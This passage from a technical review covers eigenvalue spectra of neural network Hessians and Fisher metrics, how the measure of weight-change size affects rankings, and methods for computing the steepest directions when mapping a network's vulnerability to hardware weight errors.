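When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the network still learned them all, but the spectrum changed in the opposite way, with more moderate and large eigenvalues and fewer very small ones. Flatness therefore comes partly from learning a task with real regularities, since the same network became less flat when it had to memorize arbitrary labels for the same pictures.

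### Steep directions and classes

In trained classifiers, the number of outlying eigenvalues is often close to the number of classes. Researchers first saw this in networks with thousands of weights. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) found the same pattern in a version of VGG-11 with 28 million weights and traced it to similarities between pictures of the same class.

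Papyan starts from the form of the Fisher metric that averages loss gradients over all possible labels, weighted by the network's probabilities. He sorts these gradients by the picture's true class and by the label used to compute the gradient. Ten classes give 100 groups, of which 90 pair a true class with a wrong label. The metric then splits into four parts. Three come from the average gradient of each class, the differences between class pairs, and the variation among pictures within each group. The fourth comes from the correct labels and is close to zero after training.

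Papyan's general scheme has four levels:

| Eigenvalues | Number with ten classes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Largest outlier | 1 | Average over all classes |
| Other large outliers | 9 | Differences between class averages |
| Smaller cluster | 90 | Differences between pairs of true class and wrong label |
| Main bulk | The rest | Variation among pictures within a group |

Papyan tested the scheme by removing one part of the matrix at a time and checking which eigenvalues disappeared. In VGG-11 trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class, removing the class averages eliminated the ten outliers, removing the pair differences eliminated a small separate cluster, and removing the within-group variation eliminated the main bulk.

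This network did not fit the scheme perfectly. Its cluster from class pairs lay below the main bulk instead of above it, so differences between pairs did not create its steepest directions. The test shows where the large eigenvalues come from, but not which mistakes the network would make if its weights moved along the corresponding eigenvectors.

Papyan also separated the Hessian into the Fisher metric and the residual part. For VGG-11 trained on handwritten digits, the outliers came from the Fisher metric and most of the bulk from the residual part. Most published measurements are of the Hessian, so they can be a good guide to the Fisher metric's steep directions but not to how flat its other directions are.

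### Where the flat directions come from

Having too few training examples guarantees many zero eigenvalues, but it doesn't fully explain the large group near zero. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) points out that this group remains even when there are far more training examples than weights, and that it also appears in very small networks.

Kühn and Rosenow attribute most of the flat directions to approximate symmetries. In a network without ReLU, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Multiplying the first layer's matrix by any invertible matrix and the second layer's by its inverse leaves the network's output unchanged. With 128 units between the layers, this gives 128² = 16,384 independent flat directions. The two-weight network has a single flat direction for the same reason.

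ReLU breaks most of these symmetries, but only weakly. In a small two-layer network, Kühn and Rosenow gradually added the bend in the ReLU function and tracked the eigenvalues that had been zero without it. Nearly all rose smoothly with the square of the bend's strength, and even with a full ReLU they stayed below the large eigenvalues.

They then trained a three-layer network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10. A version without ReLU should have 900 directions of high curvature, which is its nine effective outputs times the 100 input directions along which the pictures vary substantially. The other 409,980 directions should have little or no curvature, 383,232 because of symmetries and 26,748 because the pictures vary little along the remaining input directions.

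The trained network came close to this prediction. Apart from nine outliers, its 900 steepest eigenvectors had almost no overlap with the predicted flat directions, while less steep ones lay almost entirely within them. However, Kühn and Rosenow rescaled the pictures to make the 100 input directions equally important, and the eigenvectors divided less sharply without this rescaling. The network also got only 53 percent of test pictures right, well below a good convolutional network, the usual type for images. Kühn and Rosenow's convolutional test used a small artificial network with just 11 symmetry directions.

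Arjevani offers another explanation, describing trained networks as slight departures from highly symmetric settings of the weights, where many eigenvalues are exactly equal. With k classes, a group of k − 1 equal eigenvalues splits into k − 1 separate outliers when the symmetry breaks. The detailed analysis covers three-layer networks.

*Depth, Not Data* (2026) derives a gap from depth alone in networks without ReLU. If the directions that the layers pass on have about equal strength, the dominant eigenvalues exceed the nonzero bulk by a factor of roughly the number of layers. This gap is far smaller than the ones researchers measure in image classifiers.

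### Spectra of recent image models

*Hessian Surgery* (Vigna and Bontemps, 2026) measured the Hessian of ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 23.6 million weights, after fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10. Eight eigenvalues, ranging from 828.6 down to 20.5, were clearly larger than the rest. The ninth was close to zero, although networks trained on ten classes usually have nine or ten large eigenvalues. The median eigenvalue was 0.0134, about 62,000 times smaller than the largest.

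These numbers are approximate. The eight large values come from a single calculation with 128 pictures, and the largest varied by a factor of about 1.5 between runs. The median is also a poor estimate of how flat the Fisher metric is, because with 128 pictures and ten classes that metric has at most 1,280 nonzero eigenvalues, so its median would be exactly zero. A median of 0.0134 from the same pictures would have to come from the Hessian's residual part or from errors in the approximation.

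The boundary between steep and flat directions can also be gradual. In the trained ResNet20, the small eigenvalues of the Fisher metric were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. For example, about as many fell between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.0001 and 0.001. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that the ranked eigenvalues of a trained model's Gauss-Newton matrix fall exponentially, which is the same pattern. When the boundary is gradual, any cutoff for a "vulnerable" direction is partly arbitrary.

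Most published figures for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, cover only the largest eigenvalues. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) reports a top Gauss-Newton eigenvalue of 2,270 for a standard vision transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet, but a top Hessian eigenvalue of 21.9. Either the rest of the Hessian nearly cancels the Gauss-Newton part along its steepest direction, or the two calculations use different scales, so the Hessian is not a safe substitute for the Fisher metric here.

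The same work tested a transformer with a restricted form of weight matrix in some layers. Its top Gauss-Newton eigenvalue was 16 times smaller for the attention weights, which control how patches exchange information, but four times larger for the whole network. Making one part of a network less sensitive can therefore leave the worst direction elsewhere steeper.

Language models have far more outputs than image classifiers. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured the spectrum of a language model with 150 million weights and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). The spectrum often had a group of large eigenvalues followed by a long tail of smaller ones. The size of the group depended on the vocabulary, and most of the group came from the final layer, which produces one logit for each token.

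## What counts as a small change

Finding the most damaging direction means comparing perturbations of the same size, so the answer depends on how one measures size. The calculations so far used Euclidean (straight-line) length, which treats adding 0.1 to a weight of 5 and adding 0.1 to a weight of 0.01 as equally small changes. This is a convention, which Raghavan and colleagues follow when they perturb networks within a ball of radius 1 around the trained weights. They note that their eigenvalues are in units of change in performance per change in weight, so a different unit of weight change would give different eigenvalues.

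### Measuring the change as well as its effect

The output metric G measures the effect of a perturbation d as dᵀGd. A second matrix, M, can define the perturbation's squared size as dᵀMd. The most damaging perturbation of size ε maximizes dᵀGd subject to dᵀMd = ε².

At the maximum, no slight adjustment that keeps the size at ε can increase the effect. This requires the gradients of the two expressions, 2Gd and 2Md, to lie along the same line. The candidates are therefore the solutions of

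Gv = λMv,

which is called a generalized eigenvalue problem. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ shows that λ is vᵀGv divided by vᵀMv, or the squared change in the logits per unit of squared size. The worst perturbation of size ε has a predicted squared change of ε²λ₁. With Euclidean length, M is the identity matrix I, and the solutions are the ordinary eigenvectors of G.

M is often diagonal, with entries 1/sᵢ², where sᵢ is the change in weight i that counts as one unit. Expressing each change in these units turns the problem back into an ordinary eigenvalue problem for the matrix with entries sᵢGᵢⱼsⱼ.

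M has to be positive definite. Otherwise some nonzero changes would have size zero, so they could grow without limit and still count as small. This rules out using the output metric as M. Even among the directions where the output metric is positive, every eigenvalue would be 1, so the directions couldn't be ranked.

Perturbations with Gd = 0 have a predicted effect of zero no matter how we measure their size. The choice of measure can change how all the other directions rank by predicted effect.

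### Rulers for different kinds of error

If every weight is subject to noise of the same absolute strength, it is natural to measure the size of a perturbation with M = I. All perturbations of a given size then form a sphere around the trained weights.

If errors are proportional to the weights, sᵢ is |wᵢ| and M has the entries 1/wᵢ² on its diagonal. In *ASAM*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) measure changes this way in a training method that looks for the highest loss near the current weights. The method replaces the sphere of allowed changes with an ellipsoid that allows larger changes to larger weights, as *SAMSON* (2022) explains. A weight of exactly zero could not change, so Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each |wᵢ|. They also offer a version for convolutional networks in which all the weights in a filter share one sᵢ, the length of the filter's weight vector.

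If the covariance matrix Ω of a device's errors is known, the size of a perturbation d can be measured by dᵀMd, with M = Ω⁻¹. The diagonal of Ω holds each weight's noise variance. The other entries are zero if the errors are independent, but a disturbance that shifts many cells together, such as a change in a shared voltage, makes some of them nonzero. When the errors are Gaussian, all perturbations of the same size are equally likely, so the worst perturbation of a given size is the most damaging among equally likely ones.

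*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) gives the matching formula for changes in a layer's activity: weight changes with covariance Ω cause activity changes with a covariance of about JΩJᵀ. The same algebra applies to the logits. For a single image, the trace of JΩJᵀ is the average squared change in the logits, and the largest eigenvalue of JΩJᵀ is the λ₁ of the generalized problem.

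Rounding doesn't fit this scheme because it limits the error in each weight separately. The allowed perturbations form a box, which no M can describe, and the weights can rank differently as a result.

### One function at two settings

The two-weight network computes w₁w₂x, so w = (1, 1) gives the same function as w = (2, 0.5). With x = 1, the Jacobian at (1, 1) is (1, 1) and every entry of the output metric is 1. Its top eigenvalue is 2, compared with 4.25 at (2, 0.5). A step of length 0.1 along the steepest direction at each setting changes the output by 0.146 at (1, 1) and by 0.209 at (2, 0.5).

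The difference between (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) disappears when each weight's change is measured as a proportion of that weight. At (2, 0.5), the units are s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5, and every entry sᵢGᵢⱼsⱼ equals 1, as it does at (1, 1). The top eigenvalue is therefore 2 at both settings. At both, the worst perturbation of size 0.1 raises each weight by about 7 percent and changes the output by 0.146.

How we measure the size of a change also affects which weight seems more dangerous to change. At weights (2, 0.5), the worst direction under Euclidean distance is (1, 4), which mostly changes the second weight. If we instead measure each change in proportion to its weight, the worst direction is (4, 1), which mostly changes the first.

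The next table compares three sources of error by the predicted change in output from the worst perturbation whose size is one standard deviation. Since this network has only one output, this number is also the standard deviation of the output under random noise.

| Source of error | Noise in the two weights at (2, 0.5) | Output change at (2, 0.5) | Output change at (1, 1) | Worst direction at (2, 0.5) |
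|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise of 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.014 | (1, 4) |
| Noise of 1 percent of each weight | 0.02 and 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.014 | (4, 1) |
| First memory cell three times as noisy as the second | 0.03 and 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.032 | (9, 4) |

Equal noise makes (1, 1) the safer setting, proportional noise makes no difference, and the noisy first cell makes (2, 0.5) safer.

### The rescaling objection

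Multiplying the input to a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α too, so multiplying all the weights in one layer by α and dividing those in the next by α doesn't change what the network computes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this fact to criticize measures of curvature.

But the Hessian's entries for the first layer shrink by a factor of α², those for the second grow by α², and those that mix the two layers stay the same. Dinh and colleagues prove that some choice of α makes the top eigenvalue as large as one likes, provided the original Hessian is not zero. The output metric scales in the same way. At the setting (α, 1/α), the two-weight network has a top eigenvalue of α² + 1/α², which is 100.01 for weights of 10 and 0.1.

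Some researchers have disputed the idea that networks in flat regions of the loss generalize better, meaning they do better on new data. Two settings of the weights that compute the same function generalize equally well, so a measure that gives them very different sharpness values can't by itself explain generalization.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem also occurs in newer designs than plain ReLU networks, because their weights can also be rescaled without changing the network's output. Many convolutional layers feed into batch normalization, which standardizes their outputs and so cancels any overall scaling of their weights. In vision transformers, one can multiply one of the two matrices that determine attention by α and divide the other by α.

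Some rescalings do not change how directions are ranked. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) studies changes of coordinates that multiply every Hessian eigenvalue by the same factor. These can set the trace to any value, but they do not change the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. Scaling layers by different factors, however, can reorder the directions.

The steep directions may keep some of their meaning even after rescaling. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) reports that, in a test on a two-layer ReLU network, rescaling changed the Hessian's eigenvalues but not the link between its top eigenvectors and the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. The steepest directions could therefore still affect the same predictions, but a map of sensitivity to individual weights could look quite different, as it does for the two-weight network.

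### Making the measure invariant

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, attribute the inconsistency to leaving out the metric, the matrix that defines distance. The Euclidean metric is the identity matrix, so people omit it from their formulas and then forget to convert it when they change coordinates. If they convert both the Hessian H and the metric M, the trace, determinant and eigenvalues of M⁻¹H stay the same.

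In their example, the loss is the sum of the squared weights, so H = 2I. Multiplying all the weights by three to get new coordinates changes the Hessian to (2/9)I. The matrix M, which measures the size of a weight change, goes from I to (1/9)I, so M⁻¹H is still 2I. The output metric G converts in the same way as the Hessian, so the eigenvalues of M⁻¹G don't change either. These eigenvalues are the λ values of the generalized problem.

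They also measured how misleading an unconverted Hessian can be. A CIFAR-10 network trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, had a Hessian trace of about 1,532, and one trained with Adam, a popular alternative, had a trace of about 1,930. Doubling the first network's coordinates reduced its trace to 384 and halving them raised it to 6,144, but the gap between its training and test accuracy stayed at 5.2 percentage points.

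Kristiadi and colleagues study changes of coordinates, which describe the same network with different numbers. The points (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) are instead related by a symmetry, because they are different points in one weight space, and the paper leaves symmetries for future work. Its conversion rule can still convert a ruler at one point into a ruler at the other. Starting with M = I at (1, 1), the rule gives the proportional ruler at (2, 0.5), with 0.25 and 4 on the diagonal, and the top eigenvalue is 2 at both points. Starting with M = I at (2, 0.5) gives a top eigenvalue of 4.25 at both. Both choices are consistent, so invariance can't determine which eigenvalue is right. Kristiadi and colleagues also say that invariance should not decide the choice of metric, because any metric is invariant when properly converted.

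Another approach is to treat all weight settings related by a symmetry as one point. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) argues that flatness in weight space has no intrinsic meaning until one removes the symmetry directions. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, removes them for a general class of networks, but still has to choose a metric on the reduced space. For predicting hardware damage, removing these directions also discards useful information, because memory errors can push the weights along them and it helps to know that small errors of this kind are harmless.

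### Measures that include the size of the weights

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, build the correction into the measure by multiplying the top eigenvalue of a layer's Hessian by the squared length of the layer's weight vector. Scaling the layer by α multiplies the squared length by α² and divides the eigenvalue by α², so the product stays the same. This measures a change relative to the length of the whole layer's weight vector. The product can still change if one multiplies the weights into a single unit by α and divides the weights out of it by α.

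Their later measure, relative flatness, handles most of those cases as well. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, define it for one layer as the sum over all pairs of units s and t of

(w_s · w_t) × Tr(H_st).

Here w_s is the list of weights feeding into unit s, the dot product w_s · w_t measures how closely w_s and w_t align, and H_st is the block of second derivatives involving both lists. The remaining exception is scaling the units that feed into the layer, and standardizing their activity beforehand removes it.

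At a minimum of the loss, relative flatness is proportional to the average rise in loss when small random matrices mix a layer's inputs. This mixing is equivalent to adding noise to the weights, with correlated errors for units that have similar incoming weights. When memory cells err independently, their errors lack this correlation, so relative flatness does not estimate the average damage on a chip. It is also a single number for the whole layer, so it does not show in which directions the loss is steep.

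*Minimum sharpness* (2021) instead uses the smallest Hessian trace that can be reached by rescaling the weights without changing the function. For the output metric of the two-weight network, this minimum is 2, at weights (1, 1). It describes the function well enough but understates the effect of equal noise on a device that stores the weights as 2 and 0.5.

Researchers designed these measures to predict generalization, with mixed results. Petzka and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to 110 different minima on CIFAR-10 and found that relative flatness tracked the generalization gap better than four other measures. Kwon and colleagues found that measuring weight changes proportionally raised the rank correlation between sharpness and that gap from 0.17 to 0.64. But when Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an invariant measure on 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, its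 correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. None of these experiments compared predictions with the effects of actual weight errors, so they provide little evidence about which way of measuring weight changes predicts damage.

### Choosing a ruler for a vulnerability map

A vulnerability map ranks directions, layers or single weights by predicted damage. It describes the weights that a particular device stores, so two sets of weights that compute the same function can have different maps. If a memory adds equal noise to every weight, the difference between eigenvalues of 4.25 and 2 is a real difference in risk, which a measure invariant to rescaling would hide. An engineer could reduce the risk by rescaling the network before storing it.

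The physical source of the error should therefore determine M. If the noise has the same absolute size on every weight, M should be the identity matrix. If analog errors are a percentage of the intended conductance, M should be close to the proportional ruler. On a chip whose noise scales with each filter's largest weight, as in the model of Jacobson and colleagues, all the weights in a filter are measured in the same unit. Multiplying the whole filter by ten does not reduce the relative error, because the noise also grows tenfold. Where engineers have measured the spread of errors on a device, they can use it directly in Ω.

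A sensitivity map made with the Euclidean norm may still be useful on such a chip, but only if the steep directions remain steep under the chip's norm. When M is diagonal, this is easy to check by multiplying each column of the Jacobian by its unit sᵢ.

No choice of M quite fits deliberate bit flips, because an attacker's limit is the number of bits they can flip, not the size of the resulting change.

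## How the most damaging directions are computed

For a modest-sized image classifier with ten million weights, the output metric has 10¹⁴ entries, or 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Finding every eigenvector by the standard method would also take about 10²¹ operations, since the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of weights. But a vulnerability map mainly needs the few steepest directions, which one can find by multiplying the metric by a series of vectors, without constructing the full metric.

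### Products without the matrix

For one picture, the output metric times a vector v is JᵀJv. Multiplying J by v first, and then Jᵀ by the result, avoids creating the huge matrix JᵀJ.

The product Jv lists the rate at which each logit changes as the weights move along v. Forward-mode differentiation computes it in one pass from the pixels to the logits by tracking each unit's rate of change alongside its activity. Backpropagation then multiplies Jv by Jᵀ in one pass from the logits back to the weights. This is the same backward pass that computes gradients during training, except that it starts from Jv instead of the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Averaging JᵀJv over the pictures gives Gv.

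In the two-weight network at (2, 0.5), J is (0.5, 2). For v = (1, 0), the forward product is 0.5, and the backward product is 0.5 × (0.5, 2) = (0.25, 1), which is the first column of the output metric.

The Fisher metric also requires multiplying the list Jv by diag(p) − ppᵀ between the two passes. This means subtracting the list's probability-weighted average from each entry, then multiplying each result by the probability of its class. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) estimates that the whole product takes about twice as much computation as a gradient.

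To multiply the Hessian by v, one computes the gradient of the loss, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates the result. Yao and colleagues report that this second differentiation takes as much computation as one backpropagation. *Position* (2025) argues that software should treat all these matrices as operations on vectors, so that users can work with the Hessian, the Fisher metric or the empirical Fisher without worrying about how the program computes each product.

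Using a different metric for the size of a weight change adds almost no computation. If the metric is diagonal, one multiplies each entry of the vector by its unit sᵢ before the forward pass and again after the backward pass. Some calculations that seem to require inverting the metric also need only matrix-vector products. *Fixed-point acceleration on Neural Wasserstein manifolds* (Aksenov and Gutierrez Hernandez, 2026) solves linear equations in a pullback metric this way, using the conjugate gradient method.

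### Power iteration

The simplest way to get the steepest direction from these products is power iteration:

1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Gv with a forward and a backward pass for each picture, and average.
3. Record the length of Gv, which is the current estimate of the largest eigenvalue.
4. Divide Gv by its length to get the new v.
5. Repeat from step 2 until v and the estimate stop changing.

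Repeated multiplication works because each round scales the part of v along every eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. After k rounds, the part along the steepest direction has been multiplied by λ₁ᵏ and the part along the next by λ₂ᵏ, so the ratio of the first to the second changes by a factor of (λ₁/λ₂)ᵏ.

The matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), from the rounding example, has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. Starting from (1, 0), repeated multiplication by this matrix gives (1, 0.5), (1.25, 1), (1.75, 1.625) and (2.5625, 2.5). The second number is 50, 80, 93 and 98 percent of the first, so the vector approaches the steepest direction, (1, 1). Each multiplication shrinks the part along the other eigenvector, (1, -1), threefold relative to the part along (1, 1).

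Power iteration is slow to separate the top eigenvectors when their eigenvalues are nearly equal, as Karakida and colleagues predict for very wide networks. This hardly matters for finding one very damaging perturbation, because any mixture of those eigenvectors does almost as much damage as the best one. To find further eigenvectors, one can remove the parts of v along those already found and run the procedure again.

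### A single step from random noise

Power iteration can also be done with only ordinary gradients. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses this approach in a training method that penalizes sensitivity to weight changes. The method adds a small random perturbation to the weights and computes the KL divergence between the original and perturbed predictions, averaged over a batch of pictures. It then takes the gradient of that average with respect to the perturbation and rescales it to a chosen length to get the next perturbation.

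For a small perturbation d, the average KL divergence is about ½dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher metric, so its gradient is Fd. Each gradient step is one round of power iteration on F and needs no labels. The perturbation must start at a random value because the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero at the trained weights, so its gradient there is also zero.

A single multiplication by the metric can turn a random perturbation into one that lies almost entirely along the steep directions. In the earlier example of a million weights, with ten eigenvalues of 10 and the rest near 0.00001, a random perturbation has about 0.001 percent of its squared length along the ten steep directions. Multiplying by the metric stretches the steep parts a million times as much as the flat ones, which leaves about one ten-millionth of the squared length outside the steep directions.

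Kim and colleagues tested this on a network small enough to compute the full Fisher metric. The network had three layers and 5,393 weights and sorted points in a plane into three classes, each drawn from its own bell-shaped cluster. They took one step from each of 10,000 random starts. Most of the resulting perturbations lay almost entirely within the space spanned by the top three eigenvectors, and they aligned best with the one with the largest eigenvalue. With repeated steps, the procedure reached 99.77 percent of the largest possible KL divergence, and its result had a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the top eigenvector, where 1 means the same direction.

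The high cosine came from repeating the step. A single step gives a mixture of steep directions that depends on the random start, so Kim and colleagues suggest averaging their sensitivity measure over about ten starts if they use only one step. The test was also easy because a network with three classes should have only two or three very steep directions to mix, while a classifier with 1,000 classes could have hundreds. On a larger image classifier, a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues judged three steps sufficient by comparing the resulting KL divergence with that from a more thorough search.

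### Finding several directions with the Lanczos algorithm

The Lanczos algorithm finds several eigenvectors in one run by combining all the vectors it computes, whereas power iteration uses only the latest one. Like power iteration, it begins with a random vector of length 1. Each step multiplies the latest vector by G, subtracts the parts that lie along the last two vectors, and scales the remainder to length 1. After k steps, the algorithm has k vectors perpendicular to one another.

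The subtracted amounts and the lengths before scaling form a small k-by-k matrix T, which describes how G acts within the space that the k vectors span. An ordinary computer can quickly find the eigenvalues of T, and the largest ones closely approximate the largest eigenvalues of G. Each eigenvector of T gives the proportions in which to combine the k vectors to approximate an eigenvector of G.

As Miani and colleagues explain, the steps need only three vectors in memory at a time, or 120 megabytes for ten million weights. But rounding errors accumulate, and the vectors stop being perpendicular. The usual remedy is to subtract from each new vector its components along all the earlier ones, which means storing them all. For 100 vectors, this takes 4 gigabytes, which is manageable, but the memory needed grows with both the number of weights and the number of directions.

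Miani and colleagues reduce the memory by compressing each vector with a random linear map as soon as the algorithm produces it, and making the compressed vectors perpendicular at the end. They choose the map so that it changes lengths and angles only slightly. The memory for the compressed vectors then grows only logarithmically with the number of weights. They use the compressed vectors to estimate how uncertain a network is about an input, which requires only the share of a given vector that lies within the steep directions. The same share can be computed for a known change to the weights, such as the change from rounding. The compressed vectors do not directly show which weights make up each steep direction, so identifying individual weights still requires the full vectors.

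Yao and colleagues estimate the whole spectrum by running the Lanczos algorithm from several random starts and combining the small matrices it produces. This shows roughly what fraction of the eigenvalues lies in each range, but it doesn't identify the directions in which the loss is flat.

### The smaller dual matrix

When there are few pictures, a much smaller matrix can replace the metric. Let A be the matrix of stacked Jacobians for N pictures. The output metric is then AᵀA/N. Reversing the order of the product gives the dual matrix, AAᵀ/N, whose size depends on the number of pictures and logits but not on the number of weights. Each entry is the dot product of two gradients, divided by N. Researchers who study training call AAᵀ the neural tangent kernel, as do Park and colleagues.

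The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If u is an eigenvector of the dual matrix, then

AAᵀu/N = λu.

Multiplying both sides by Aᵀ gives

(AᵀA/N)(Aᵀu) = λ(Aᵀu).

So Aᵀu is an eigenvector of the output metric with the same eigenvalue. It is a direction in weight space, and one backward pass over the pictures computes it from u.

For the two-weight network with inputs of 1 and 3, the rows of A are (0.5, 2) and (1.5, 6). The dual matrix has the rows (2.125, 6.375) and (6.375, 19.125), and its only nonzero eigenvalue is 21.25, the same as the output metric's. The corresponding eigenvector is (1, 3). Multiplying it by Aᵀ gives (5, 20), which is parallel to the steep direction (0.5, 2).

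The dual matrix has a million entries for 100 pictures and ten classes, however large the network is. For all 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, it has 2.5 × 10¹¹ entries and takes up a terabyte, so it suits small samples. The Fisher metric requires first multiplying each picture's Jacobian by a matrix square root of diag(p) − ppᵀ.

### Sketching a whole dataset

Power iteration and the Lanczos algorithm must go through all the pictures again for every matrix-vector product. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) finds the top eigenvectors of a dataset's Fisher metric in a single pass. The method is meant to detect inputs unlike the training data by checking whether the network's output on an input depends on weight directions that had little effect on its outputs for the training pictures.

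Sharma and colleagues multiply each picture's Fisher matrix by a fixed set of random vectors and add the results to a running total. Because multiplication distributes over addition, the total equals the product of the whole dataset's Fisher metric with the same random vectors. This total, called a sketch, is much smaller than the metric but is enough to approximate its steepest directions. Under the rule they follow, recovering k directions requires at least 6k + 4 random vectors. Ten directions require 64 vectors, which take up about 2.6 gigabytes for a network with ten million weights.

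The sketch needs one backward pass per logit for each picture, so ten for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Twenty Lanczos steps need twenty forward and twenty backward passes per picture, regardless of the number of classes. The sketch therefore takes less computation than Lanczos for ten classes but more for a thousand, unless one samples the logits.

Memory was the tighter limit for Sharma and colleagues. For their larger networks, they tried computing the sketch for only the last 15 percent of the layers, and this often improved detection. They suspect that the early layers respond to generic patterns found in most images. This is a reasonable way to save memory when detecting unusual inputs, but a vulnerability map restricted to the same layers would miss any damaging errors in the early ones.

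Park and colleagues use the same kind of sketch when training a network to learn new tasks from a few examples. They compute the directions partway through training and keep them, arguing that the Jacobian changes most at the beginning. Someone predicting hardware damage doesn't need this approximation, because they can compute the directions from the finished weights.

### Estimating the trace

The trace gives the average damage from random perturbations, and computing it separately for each layer gives a simple ranking of layers. This requires no eigenvectors, but the matrix isn't stored, so its diagonal entries can't be summed directly.

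Hutchinson's method is the standard way to estimate the trace of the Hessian H, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. It sets each entry of a vector v to +1 or −1 at random and computes vᵀHv. In this product, each diagonal entry of H is multiplied by 1, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. Each off-diagonal entry is multiplied by +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its contribution averages to zero over many random vectors.

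The output metric of the two-weight network has rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 4). The probe (1, 1) gives 6.25 and the probe (1, −1) gives 2.25. Their average is the trace, 4.25, but the off-diagonal entries put each estimate off by 2. Zandonati and colleagues give the variance of a single-probe estimate as twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, which here is 4.

Computing the trace of the empirical Fisher requires no probes. The trace is the average squared length of the loss gradients for individual pictures, so the only randomness comes from which pictures are sampled. Zandonati and colleagues compared the two methods on four ImageNet classifiers, using batches of 32 pictures, and scaled the variances by the size of the trace to make them comparable.

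| Network | Variance, empirical Fisher | Variance, Hessian | Time per iteration, empirical Fisher (ms) | Time per iteration, Hessian (ms) | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.15 | 1.09 | 48 | 187 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.31 | 6.91 | 152 | 639 | 94 |
| Inception-V3 | 0.43 | 13.62 | 235 | 905 | 122 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.24 | 4.81 | 59 | 2,574 | 894 |

The number of iterations needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so the speedup is the ratio of the variances times the ratio of the iteration times. For three of the networks, a Hessian iteration took about four times as long, and most of the speedup came from the lower variance. For MobileNet-V2, it took 44 times as long. Since a Hessian product should take only a few times as long to compute as a gradient, the speedup of 894 is probably due in large part to how the software handled that network, and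 other software might give a very different result.

Small batches made the Hessian estimates erratic. With 16 pictures per batch, two runs on MobileNet-V2 had variances of about 10, and a third had 5,092. The empirical Fisher's variance fell steadily as the batches grew.

These speedups come from replacing one matrix with another, and the empirical Fisher can be badly wrong for a network that fits its training data closely. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) computes the trace of the true Fisher metric while keeping most of the speed. It averages the squared length of the gradients, using labels drawn from the network's predicted probabilities instead of the correct labels.

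According to that work, estimates from gradients at a single point can be noisy if the loss varies irregularly nearby. It describes this as harmless for ResNets, but for some other networks it instead derives the trace from how much noise can be added to each weight before the loss rises too far.

For the output layer alone, there is an exact formula. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature*, compute the trace for one picture as

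(1 + |h|²)(1 − p₁² − … − p_K²),

where h is the list of activities entering the output layer and the 1 accounts for the bias terms. The logits are linear in this layer's weights, so the Hessian and the Fisher metric are the same. The second factor is 0.50 for the earlier cat, dog and horse probabilities, but only about 0.006 for a network that is 99.7 percent sure of its answer.

### How the choice of pictures affects the map

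All these methods average over a sample of pictures, so the metric depends on the sample. In the earlier example of shared gradients, every picture's gradient has a squared length of 1, half along a common direction and half along a direction of its own. With one picture, the top eigenvalue is 1, and only half of the top eigenvector's squared length lies along the common direction. With ten pictures, the eigenvalue falls to 0.55 and that share rises to 91 percent, and with 1,000 pictures they are 0.5005 and 99.9 percent.

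A small sample can therefore give a good estimate of the steepest direction if many pictures share that direction. On average, though, it overstates the largest eigenvalue, because the top eigenvector partly fits the peculiarities of the sample. Estimates of the less steep directions are much less reliable. In this example, all the other nonzero eigenvalues equal 0.5 divided by the number of pictures, so their size depends only on the number of pictures used. Repeating the calculation with a second sample is a simple way to check which directions are stable.

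Networks are usually more confident about training pictures than about new ones, which makes the Fisher metric smaller on the training set. Zandonati and colleagues computed their quantization score from training pictures. In one experiment, the score's correlation with accuracy was 0.98 on the training set but 0.90 on the test set. Neither the output metric nor the Fisher metric needs labels, so one can compute both from unlabeled pictures like those the network will be used on. Kim and colleagues did this with 5,000 pictures kept out of training.

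The balance of classes matters for a similar reason. The metric of a mixed sample is the average of the metrics for each class, weighted by how many pictures each class has. Suppose one of ten classes has a trace four times that of each of the others. Raising its share of the sample from 10 to 19 percent would raise the overall trace by 21 percent, even though the network's weights would be the same. It could also move directions that affect this class higher in the ranking.

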